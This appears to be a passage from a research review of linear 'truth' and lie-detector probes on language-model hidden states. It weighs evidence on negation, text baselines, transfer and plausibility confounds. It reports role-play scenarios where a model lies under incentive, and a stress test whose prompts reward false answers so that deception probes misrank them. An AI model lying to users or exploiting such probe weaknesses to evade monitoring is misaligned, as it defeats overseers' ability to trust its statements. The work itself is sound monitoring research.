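By layer 16, the first direction accounted for more of the variation and the second was weakening. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the two are equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional truth subspace that Bürger and colleagues found as one stage in a transition across layers.

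The formula used for the number plots fits these results. Let $d$ now be $+1$ if the city belongs to the country and $-1$ if it doesn't. In affirmative statements $d=t$, and in negated ones $d=-t$. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_d$ are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the two true-minus-false directions is

$$\frac{|\theta_t|^2-|\theta_d|^2}{|\theta_t|^2+|\theta_d|^2}.$$

Treating the shares of variation as squared lengths gives a cosine of about $-0.62$ (128 degrees) at layer 7 and 0 (a right angle) at layer 12. When the cosine is negative, a probe trained on affirmative statements will tend to label true negated statements false and false ones true.

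Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture "sentence polarity", meaning whether a statement is negated, and may reflect surface features instead of truth. The second claim is well supported, but "polarity" is a confusing name for what the probe uses. None of the ordinary city statements is negated, so negation can't separate the true ones from the false ones. A weighted list of words can't either, because the label depends on the combination of city and country. The probe is almost perfect at layer 8, so it must be using a feature that already combines the two names, probably the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed. An early-layer probe on city statements is therefore confounded, but not by the kind of wording effect that a text-only or input-embedding baseline would measure. The study includes neither baseline.

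Results on two harder tasks in the same study give an idea of how much association can explain. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", where the wrong answers were off by at most 10, probes were accurate only in later layers. For statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, AUROC reached only about 0.75, compared with nearly 1 for lists of two. Most of the drop occurred when a third city was added. With two cities, checking each one against the country is often enough, while a longer list requires counting. But a model that counts badly would produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't show which feature the probe uses on the simple statements.

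Accuracy also rises with depth on less uniform data. *DePass* (2025) reports classifiers trained on CounterFact and TruthfulQA for each layer of Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers. N-grams are unlikely to account for much of this accuracy on CounterFact, where Garg measured a floor of 53%. They could account for more of it on TruthfulQA, where negation and length are useful cues.

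### Small models and text baselines

There appears to be no published input-embedding baseline for the city, number-comparison or CommonClaim statements in a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The closest results are the layer-by-layer curves for Gemma 2 2B in the study by Poulis and colleagues. These curves come from activations at the final full stop, so they can't separate the arrival of information about the words at that position from later computation. In all four of the study's models, probes transferred well between ordinary, negated and combined city statements. This suggests that even a model with 2.1 billion parameters isn't limited to surface features, at least for well-known facts about cities.

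Two studies of small models include text baselines, though neither trains probes to tell true statements from false ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether the hidden state before the first word of an answer predicts a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended.

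Each probe had to beat the strongest of four baselines that did not use the hidden state. The first was a TF-IDF classifier on the question. The second used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned, the third added the subject area, and the fourth added a human label for the expected difficulty. The difficulty label is not part of the text, so the fourth baseline is a stricter test than a text-only one.

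| What the probe predicts | Strongest baseline | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, events before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Whether the event came after the cutoff | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff only | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

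The fourth row shows that high accuracy can mean little. The probe identified events after the cutoff 98.2% of the time, but nearly every such question named a year, and the text features were almost as accurate. The probe recovered 12% of the headroom above the strongest baseline for correct answers and 41% for refusals, where that baseline was TF-IDF. The small gains for correctness are within the variation between test folds. They may also be slightly inflated, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

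Kazei argues that a refusal is the model's own decision, so some hidden state must encode it, but that a model need not represent whether its answer is true. The probe for refusals did best in the last layer, and its direction corresponded to "As", the first word of most refusals. The probe seems to have detected the word the model was about to produce.

However, whether the gain over TF-IDF is larger for refusals or for correctness depends on which model grades the answers. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. When a Gemini model with web search graded the same answers, the gain rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness and fell from 7.7 to 3.9 for refusals.

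Results from other models also don't fit a simple effect of size. For refusals, the gain over the strongest baseline was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. For correctness on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the gain was 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 in Qwen3-4B and 24.9 in Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama model is smaller than Qwen3-4B, so the number of parameters can't explain its larger gain. Kazei suggests that the cause may be a stage of Llama's training in which the model learned to refuse questions it tended to get wrong.

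These questions don't contain an answer that could be true or false, so the text baselines measure how well a question's wording predicts its difficulty for the model, which is different from what Garg's floors measure. The study supports using text baselines for small models, but it doesn't show how much of a truth probe's accuracy comes from wording.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) comes closer, because the model judged statements instead of answering questions. However, the target was coherence rather than truth, and a false statement such as "Paris is in Vietnam" is still coherent. In the study, "A square is drawn inside a circle" counted as coherent, and a description of a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle did not.

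The 85 items came from 17 philosophical puzzles. Each puzzle had one standard wording, three rewordings and a similar but coherent control. Lee kept all five versions of a puzzle in the same test fold, so the probe was never tested on a reworded copy of a training item. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79. A baseline using only the number of tokens scored 0.54, a TF-IDF classifier on words scored 0.49, and one on character n-grams scored 0.52. Shuffling the labels within each puzzle rarely produced a score as high as the probe's, even after a correction for testing 35 depths ($P=0.018$).

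There were only 17 coherent statements, so one extra mistake among them lowers balanced accuracy by about 3 points. Every coherent statement was also a control, and Lee acknowledges that the probe may have detected something about how the controls were written. The text baselines reduce this worry but don't remove it. With about 68 training statements on 13 or 14 puzzles, a TF-IDF classifier has little chance to learn which words matter for a puzzle it hasn't seen, while the probe starts with vectors that already relate those words to each other.

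An average of the input embeddings would have given the baseline the same advantage. Lee did test a probe on the model's embedding output. It scored 0.50, which Lee took as a sign that information about coherence is weak or absent at the input. But that probe used only the final token of the prompt, which was presumably the same in every prompt, so it would have scored 0.50 even if a single earlier word had revealed every label.

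## Tests on statements with other topics or wording

Researchers can check what a trained probe relies on by testing it on a dataset with different words. If a probe has learned to associate "China" with falsehood, its accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary should be close to 50%, because the word doesn't appear in them. A probe that detects truth should still be accurate.

This reasoning has an exception. Suppose each hidden state is a sum of truth, one cue and noise, $h=t\,\theta_t+c\,\theta_c+\text{noise}$, and the probe's direction is $\theta_t+b\,\theta_c$. Let $r$ be the average of $t\times c$ in the test dataset. It is 1 if the cue always agrees with the label, 0 if the two are unrelated, and $-1$ if they always disagree. If half of the test statements are true and the two directions are at right angles, the average gap between true and false statements along the probe's direction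 is

$$2\left(|\theta_t|^2+b\,r\,|\theta_c|^2\right).$$

If a model has no truth direction, only the second term remains, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50% only if $r$ is zero. The probe transfers well without detecting truth if the cue also correlates with truth in the test dataset, and its accuracy drops below 50% if the cue correlates with falsehood there.

A probe can also fail on a new dataset because of its threshold. The average hidden state for translations differs from the average for cities, so a threshold that works for city statements may give every translation the same label. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by centring their data. Many other studies report AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the statements.

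### Held-out topics and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on five True-False topics and tested them on the sixth, so the accuracy of 71% to 83% can't depend on words that occur in only one topic, such as the names of animal classes. But they trained only on affirmative statements, as Bürger and colleagues point out. Most of the false ones also contained a value from the wrong row of a table, so a classifier could succeed on every topic by detecting a subject and a value that don't belong together.

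In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the same kind of classifier on statements with "not" added. According to Bürger and colleagues, the classifier failed, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. Marks and Tegmark describe similar failures in probes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction that separates pairs of statements with opposite truth values.

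Adding "not" to a statement is a demanding test because it reverses the label but keeps the subject, the value and the topic. Any cue that predicted the original label from those three alone will predict the wrong label for the negated statement. However, a probe's failure on negated statements does not show that the language model lacks a representation of truth, because training only on affirmative statements does not favor truth over such a cue.

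### Transfer compared with a text-only floor

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a few of their datasets and tested them on all the others. Garg later measured a transfer floor for four of these tests by training text classifiers on the same source dataset and scoring them on the same target dataset without retraining. The table compares these floors with the published accuracies of mass-mean probes on two Llama 2 models. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

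| Trained on | Tested on | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes recover 92% to 98% of the headroom, so word patterns from the training statements can't account for their accuracy.

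However, the text classifier's score of 0.49 does little to rule out other explanations. A classifier based on word counts would score about 50% on any two datasets with separate vocabularies, even if they shared a cue that a language model could detect. Averaged input embeddings would be a stricter baseline because they can connect different words with related meanings.

Text classifiers can transfer between datasets that share wording. In Garg's analysis of probes for user attributes, a text classifier trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 identified the user's age group in conversations written by Llama-2-Chat with 88% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For gender, it reached 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wording can therefore still help a classifier on a new dataset, so it is worth measuring a text classifier's accuracy there even when the result seems obvious.

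### Why cues reverse

In the last two rows of the table, text classifiers do much worse than guessing. A classifier trained on larger-than statements learns weights for the numbers that give the wrong label for every smaller-than statement, because the same two numbers in the same order have the opposite label.

The 13-billion-parameter model's probe makes nearly the same mistake and scores 7%. It must rely mostly on which number is larger, as the plots of this model's hidden states suggested. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scores 55%. In this model's plots, the two datasets separated along a common direction, but training on larger-than statements alone evidently did not isolate that direction. A score close to 50% means that the truth term and the reversed cue roughly cancel in the formula above.

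The floor of 35% for cities has a different cause. Every pair in the negated city dataset also occurs in the original, with the opposite label. Gradient boosting memorised the labels of some of these pairs during training, and those labels were wrong for the negated versions. It was almost useless on new pairs. The linear text classifier, which can't store combinations of names, scored 47%. Garg's method selected boosting because it did slightly better on held-out city statements, although no classifier did well there.

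The 70-billion-parameter model's probe had an accuracy of 37%. The association between a city and its country, which remains when "not" is added, is a more likely cause than memorised pairs. A mass-mean direction depends on averages over about 600 true and 600 false training statements, so no single pair has much influence on it. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 75%, so the larger model did worse on this test, although it did better on the number test. Both floors are too far below chance for Garg to calculate a share of the headroom.

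### Training on statements and their opposites

If a cue agrees with the label in one dataset and disagrees with it in another, a probe trained on both can't gain from it. For city statements, let $h=t\,\theta_t+d\,\theta_d+\text{noise}$ as before, where the association $d$ equals $t$ in affirmative statements and $-t$ in negated ones. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training statements are affirmative, half of each type are true, and each type has been centred. The mass-mean direction is then

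$$\theta_{mm}=2\left[\theta_t+(2\alpha-1)\,\theta_d\right].$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and the association term disappears. The mix doesn't have to be exactly equal for the probe to work. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_d$ are at right angles, the probe ranks negated statements correctly on average when

$$|\theta_t|^2>(2\alpha-1)\,|\theta_d|^2.$$

Suppose association is twice as prominent as truth, so that $|\theta_d|^2=4|\theta_t|^2$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will then rank false negated statements above true ones. It will rank them correctly if more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated.

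Marks and Tegmark found that probes did better on average across the other datasets when the training data included opposite statements. Most of the gain from adding negated city statements was on negated translations, so it mainly shows that the probes learned to handle "not". The gain from adding smaller-than to larger-than statements is more informative, because the other test datasets contain no number comparisons and familiar wording therefore can't explain it. This gain probably comes from removing the number-order cue from the probe's direction.

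In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities did poorly on average, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. These probes were 99% accurate on negated translations, so other test datasets must have lowered the average.

Training a probe on statements and their opposites removes only the cues whose relation to the label reverses under negation. The probe can still learn a cue that matches the label in both versions. For example, it could learn length if true statements, affirmative or negated, are usually longer than false ones.

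### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues used this idea to explain why only some probes fail on negated statements. They call $\theta_t$ the general truth direction and $\theta_d$ the polarity-sensitive truth direction, where polarity means whether a statement is affirmative or negated. They estimate both by least squares, finding the directions that best reproduce the hidden states given each statement's truth and polarity.

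Half the difference between the average true and false hidden states is $\theta_t+\theta_d$ for affirmative statements and $\theta_t-\theta_d$ for negated ones. Averaging these two vectors gives the estimate of $\theta_t$, and halving their difference gives the estimate of $\theta_d$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $\theta_t+\theta_d$, so how well it does on negated statements depends on whether $\theta_t$ or $\theta_d$ is larger.

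In LLaMA 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were mixed. Bürger and colleagues also estimated the general and polarity-sensitive directions with one topic left out and tested them on that topic. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

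They then compared four classifiers on held-out topics, after training them on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. One was their own method, TTPD, which fits logistic regression to each statement's position along two directions, the general truth direction and one that separates affirmative from negated statements. They also tested the classifiers on role-play conversations in which LLaMA 3 8B sometimes had an incentive to lie, for example as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites.

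| Method | Held-out topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Mass-mean | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression did best on new topics but much worse than TTPD on the role-plays. Testing a probe on new topics with familiar sentence patterns is therefore a poor way to predict how it will do on statements that differ more from its training data.

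The role-play figures come from 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful answers, which one author identified by hand. The scenarios had versions with and without an incentive to lie, so the lies and the truthful answers tended to follow different prompts. A probe could therefore have scored well by responding to the hidden problem in the prompt instead of to lying. A text-only transfer floor, the score of a simple text classifier trained on factual statements and tested on these answers, would not fully settle this, but it would show how much of the difference such a classifier could detect.

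In the same study, Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states for city statements and trained a new probe on what was left. The probe still separated true from false city statements, but one trained this way on both affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has features that correlate with truth only in that topic, and they give this as a reason to train on equal numbers of statements from every topic.

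The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma and Mistral families and in LLaMA 2 13B. In LLaMA 3 8B, the two main directions account for over 60% of the variation in the averages of true and false statements, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw hidden states. Most of the variation between individual statements is thus outside these two directions, and a probe could pick up many other features.

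### Negation in weaker and stronger models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes failed transfer to the language model rather than the probe. For each of the six topics that Bürger and colleagues used, the study trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. It counted transfer on a topic as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
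|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The standard for success was low, since an AUROC of 0.51 would have met it. If a probe had a 50% chance of success on each topic, it would succeed on at least four of six about a third of the time. It would succeed on all six in fewer than 2% of cases, and failing on all six would be equally rare. The complete failure in Llama 2 7B is therefore as informative as the complete success in the largest instruction-tuned model. It suggests that the probe relies on a cue that negation reverses, because an uninformative direction would probably have succeeded on some topics by luck.

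In Llama 2 13B Chat and larger models, the type of probe made little difference. This supports the view that a better training algorithm would not have fixed the classifiers that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. Different training data might have, because the hidden states may contain a truth direction that a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes with association. The study's comparison of models does not test that possibility, because every probe in it was trained only on affirmative statements.

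### Combined statements and questions

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single affirmative and negated statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or". They did better with "and" on the topics of animal classes, element symbols and translations. The training data covered all the facts in the combined statements, so only the sentence form was new.

This kind of transfer does little to show whether a probe tracks truth or association. Suppose a probe scores how strongly the names in each part of a statement are associated, then adds the scores. An "and" statement is true only if both parts are true, so true statements have two associated pairs and false ones have one or none. An "or" statement is true if at least one part is, so true statements have one or two associated pairs and false ones have none. For both types, the sum ranks every true statement above every false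 one. The threshold between true and false differs for "and" and "or", but AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

The same study then tested the probes on questions followed by an answer. It used 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and gave each question a right and a wrong answer. It also used TriviaQA questions, each with 20 answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated itself. The probes did better than chance on both datasets, and generally improved when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, they did about as well when the last three of the five examples had wrong answers as when all five were correct, so they seem to respond to the final answer instead of the overall reliability of the text.

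Probes trained on MMLU generally did worse on it than probes trained on the simple statements. This is hard to explain if the simple-statement probes depended on the wording of their training data, because only the MMLU probes were trained on the exam format.

A test of whether a probe can filter TriviaQA answers shows the size of the effect most clearly. Of the generated answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it kept 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was therefore about 67%, 12 points higher than accepting every answer. Filtering the answers by the model's own confidence, or with a text classifier, would show whether the probe was needed for that gain.

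### When familiar facts look unfamiliar

A probe can fail to transfer because it learned the wrong feature or because the model's hidden states no longer separate true from false statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility. They altered true and false statements and trained new probes on the altered text, so the probes did not have to generalize from the original wording.

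The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and machine translation into French and Spanish. As a measure of how unfamiliar the text was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a statement with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that text.

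Across ten models, four datasets and more than 2,000 probes, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as perplexity rose. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on True-False. Regressing AUROC on perplexity gave slopes of $-0.43$ for linear probes and $-0.46$ for small neural networks. Asking the model whether each statement was true, without any probe, gave a steeper slope of $-0.64$, so the decline is not specific to probes.

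The neural-network probes had the steepest slope in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ($-1.53$), and the flattest in Gemma 3 4B ($-0.07$). By contrast, larger Llama models were slightly more robust on direct questions. On MMLU, the slope for the 8B model was $-1.76$.

The slopes show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope can't be below $-1$ in a regression with one predictor. The slope for MMLU is also given as $-0.53$ in a second analysis of the same model and type of probe. The decline in that analysis was similar when only questions the model had answered correctly were included, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

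Two alterations did not follow the general pattern. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered AUROC sharply. Negation changed neither, so a neural-network probe trained on negated True-False statements worked about as well as one trained on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure on negation comes from the trained probe, not the hidden states. This agrees with the two-direction account, in which true and false statements stay far apart after negation but in a different direction.

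They take the broader decline as evidence that the way models represent truth depends on how closely a statement resembles their training text. Another explanation is that the model sometimes failed to recognise the words. A typo can break a familiar name into unfamiliar tokens, and a single changed letter in a chemical symbol can turn a true statement into a false one. Machine translation can also introduce errors. Altered text is also more varied, which makes it harder to learn from the same number of examples. These effects would lower AUROC even if the model represented truth well for every statement it understood.

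### Why the results differ

Favourable and unfavourable results exist for almost every kind of change.

| What changes | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 92% to 95% accuracy for three methods on held-out topics in LLaMA 3 8B | What remains of the city direction after removing the two shared directions fails on other topics |
| "Not" added, affirmative training only | Better than chance on all six topics in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Worse than chance on all six in Llama 2 7B; 37% accuracy on cities in Llama 2 70B |
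| Topic and template, opposites in training | 96% to 99% accuracy in Llama 2 13B and 70B | Poor average for one mass-mean probe in Llama 2 70B |
| Statements to questions | Better than chance on MMLU and TriviaQA | About 35% of wrong TriviaQA answers rejected |
| Language | Accuracy in German a few points below English | Sharp drop in French and Spanish, even with new probes |
| Spelling and word order | Very little decline in Gemma 3 4B | Steady decline in most models |

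The language model accounts for part of the difference. Probes on Llama 2 7B failed wherever negation reversed the label, while those on newer or more capable models often still worked. But size alone is a poor predictor. Probes did worse on Llama 2 70B than on Llama 2 13B when tested on negated statements about cities, and the largest model in the study by Haller and colleagues had the steepest decline. The studies also probed different layers, and Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 13B the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers and aligned in later ones.

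The training mix has a clearer effect. Nearly all the results below 50% come from probes trained on only one side of a contrast, either affirmative statements or larger-than statements. Probes trained on both sides did well on most new topics, even in Llama 2. Researchers should therefore train on both sides when testing whether a model has a truth direction. To find out what a published probe relied on, they should test it on the side missing from its training data.

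The kind of change also matters. The old cues usually still predict the right label after a change of topic, the addition of a conjunction or a careful translation, but they predict the wrong label after negation or a reversed comparison. Typos and odd word order may prevent the model from retrieving the fact. The results for translation could differ because the translations varied in quality. Bürger and colleagues tested the first 50 statements from each dataset, and a native speaker checked the German, while Haller and colleagues used a machine-translation model for the French and Spanish.

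Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which truth probes failed to transfer between datasets and tasks, including *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), and one in which probes transferred between tasks that required similar skills. A probe that transfers well among short factual statements may therefore fail on arithmetic or long answers, which need different skills.

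### Properties that two datasets share

Successful transfer rules out cues specific to the training dataset, but not a property other than truth that correlates with the label in both datasets. One such property is close association between two terms, such as Paris and France, "silla" and "chair", or an inventor and their home country. Randomly chosen false values are rarely associated with the subject of the statement, so a probe that detects association could transfer between affirmative datasets on all these topics with almost no loss of accuracy.

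Two of the tests in Garg's comparison are harder to explain this way. In the combined number datasets, every pair of numbers occurs equally often in true and false statements, so a probe can't learn that associated words indicate truth. In the combined city datasets, associated words indicate truth in half of the statements and falsehood in the other half. Text probability, another possible shared property, correlates positively with truth in the translations but negatively in their negated versions.

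A slightly more complicated feature also fits the negated statements. A model could detect whether two names are closely associated and reverse the result when the sentence contains "not". This feature gives the correct label for every city and translation statement, because the false pairings are random. It would give the wrong label for "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false even though the names are closely associated. Transfer between the city and translation datasets can't distinguish this feature from truth, because neither dataset has false statements of that kind.

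## Datasets that separate truth from familiarity and plausibility

Several research groups have built datasets with plausible false statements, improbable true answers, or names absent from language models' training data. A probe that relies on plausibility or familiarity instead of truth should be less accurate on these datasets.

Accuracy can also fall because the model doesn't know the answers. Suppose its hidden states separate true from false for a share $k$ of the statements and contain no information about truth for the rest. A perfect truth probe then has an accuracy of

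$$k+\frac{1-k}{2}=\frac{1+k}{2},$$

which is 75% if the model knows half of the facts. Missing knowledge can lower accuracy to 50% but no further, unless the model has mostly learned the wrong answers. A cue that points the wrong way can lower it to zero. A score far below 50% is therefore good evidence of a confound, while a smaller drop is ambiguous unless the researchers also measure what the model knows.

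### Probable text with no truth value

Marks and Tegmark tested whether probability alone could account for their results. They used the original 13-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens without a prompt. Each text ends in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The texts are not factual claims. One breaks off midway through a description of a market study, and another midway through a question about installing Python. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of ending apart can learn about probability, but its training data has no truth labels.

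How well such a probe should do on true and false statements depends on the correlation $r$ between truth and log probability. Suppose half of the statements are true, and the log probabilities of true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width. A classifier that labels the more probable statements true, with its threshold halfway between the two averages, then has an accuracy of

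$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table applies this formula to the correlations that Marks and Tegmark measured with Llama 2 70B. The accuracies are calculations, not measurements.

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Accuracy from log probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.95 | Over 99% |
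| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 3% |

The real probes followed this pattern. Those trained on likely and unlikely text were accurate on the translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. Their average accuracy was poor, although shifting hidden states along their direction did change the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models linearly represent information about truth beyond the plausibility of text.

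The failure of these probes shows that a probability direction is a poor substitute for a truth direction, but a probe trained on true and false statements could still use both directions. The successful transfer to negated translations is better evidence, because a probe that relied on probability would have got nearly all of them wrong.

A probe trained on the likely and unlikely texts could learn to detect odd endings rather than low probability, because the most likely next token is often a common word, while the 100th most likely may be rare or ungrammatical. Such a probe would be useless on the city and translation statements, which are all grammatical and end in a full stop. A better probability detector may therefore score higher than the poor average suggests.

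### Plausible false statements

Servedio and colleagues made the false statements in True-False more plausible. The new ones depend on the language model under test. For each true sentence, the procedure is:

1. Make a false sentence from every other value of the same property, and calculate the model's perplexity for each.
2. Discard the fact unless the true sentence is among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, which they treat as a sign that the model knows it.
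3. Keep only the false sentences whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence.
4. Draw one at random from up to ten of the most plausible, giving more weight to those with lower perplexity.

For Llama 2 7B, this changed the false chemical symbol for tantalum from "Cs" to "Tm", which at least starts with the right letter.

The limit in step 3 is strict. If the true and false sentences both have $N$ tokens, the definition of perplexity gives

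$$\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}=\left(\frac{\text{perplexity of true}}{\text{perplexity of false}}\right)^{N}>1.1^{-N}.$$

A false sentence of ten tokens must therefore be at least 39% as probable as the true one. Many false sentences were more probable than the true one, so a probe that used higher probability to predict truth would often have been wrong.

Servedio and colleagues tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on Llama 2 7B and on OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta. The new datasets have 1,570 sentences for Llama and 1,602 for OPT, on the five topics that came from tables. These are the results for layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, where accuracy was highest:

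| Topic | Original statements | Plausible false statements | Plausible false statements, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

The classifier in the last column was also trained on the new kind of statement. The three averages for OPT-6.7B at its best layer were 72%, 65% and 64%.

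The small change for cities suggests that the probe did not depend much on implausible countries. The comparison isn't exact, because Servedio and colleagues left out the original city topic's sentences about whether a name belonged to a city or a country. The drop for animals is much larger. There were only 116 animal sentences, so the 58% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is too small to explain a 20-point drop.

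Retraining the probe on the new datasets roughly tests whether the drop comes from the probe or the model. If the probe had mainly learned plausibility from the original statements, training it on data without that cue should have helped. Retraining recovered only about two of the nine lost points for Llama and none for OPT, which suggests that the models' hidden states separate these statements less well. However, the new datasets have less than a third as many sentences on these topics, which alone could have lowered the retrained probe's accuracy.

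The filter in step 2 is meant to remove facts the model has not learned, but it may let some through. Servedio and colleagues found that the models consistently gave some values low perplexity whatever the subject, so a true sentence could pass the filter because its value was common. They also acknowledge evidence that models often assign similar perplexity to text they were trained on and text they were not trained on. By the formula above, a perfect truth probe would show the same fall from 83% to 74% if the model could tell true from false for 66% of the original statements and 49% of the new ones.

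The procedure may also introduce a lexical confound. If a model rates "forest" as a likely habitat for most animals, the procedure will often choose "forest" as the plausible wrong answer. If forest is the correct habitat in 10 sentences and the false one in 20, only a third of the sentences that mention it are true. A probe tested on a new topic could exploit this only for values that several topics share, such as countries.

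In a second experiment, Servedio and colleagues had each model generate the false statements as well as the true ones. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, had GPT-4o mini mark them against the reference answer, and kept the questions that the generating model got right about half the time. The subject of a question is therefore almost no help in predicting whether an answer to it is true.

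Classifiers trained on such statements were much less accurate, averaging at most 59% for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7B. Servedio and colleagues assume that a model that gives both right and wrong answers to a question knows the fact but sometimes hallucinates. But a model guessing between two candidates would also be right about half the time. The selection may therefore favour questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and even a perfect truth probe would do badly on those.

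### False answers that the context makes likely

Earlier text in a prompt can make a model assign a low probability to a correct answer that it would otherwise give. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used this effect to build a dataset in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Each prompt contains questions with incorrect answers and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes the model more likely to answer the next question incorrectly than correctly. A probe that tracks probability instead of truth will therefore rank the false answers above the true ones.

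They tested existing probes for truth, lying and deception on Llama 3.3 70B, along with a version of the truth probe adapted to chat. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | AUROC when the false answer is more likely |
|---|---|
| City and translation statements with their negations, as assistant replies | 1.000 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 1.000 |
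| City and translation statements with their negations, as plain text | 0.982 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 |
| Role-plays with a reason to deceive or to be truthful | 0.720 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 |

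Three of the probes ranked the answers almost perfectly, so the model's hidden states distinguish correct from incorrect answers in this dataset. The other probes' low scores therefore can't be explained by the model lacking the knowledge. None of the probes relies on probability alone, since that would give an AUROC close to 0. Most seem to combine probability, or something related to it, with truth.

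Both probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements did well, as expected, because the negated statements in their training data made probability an unreliable cue to truth.

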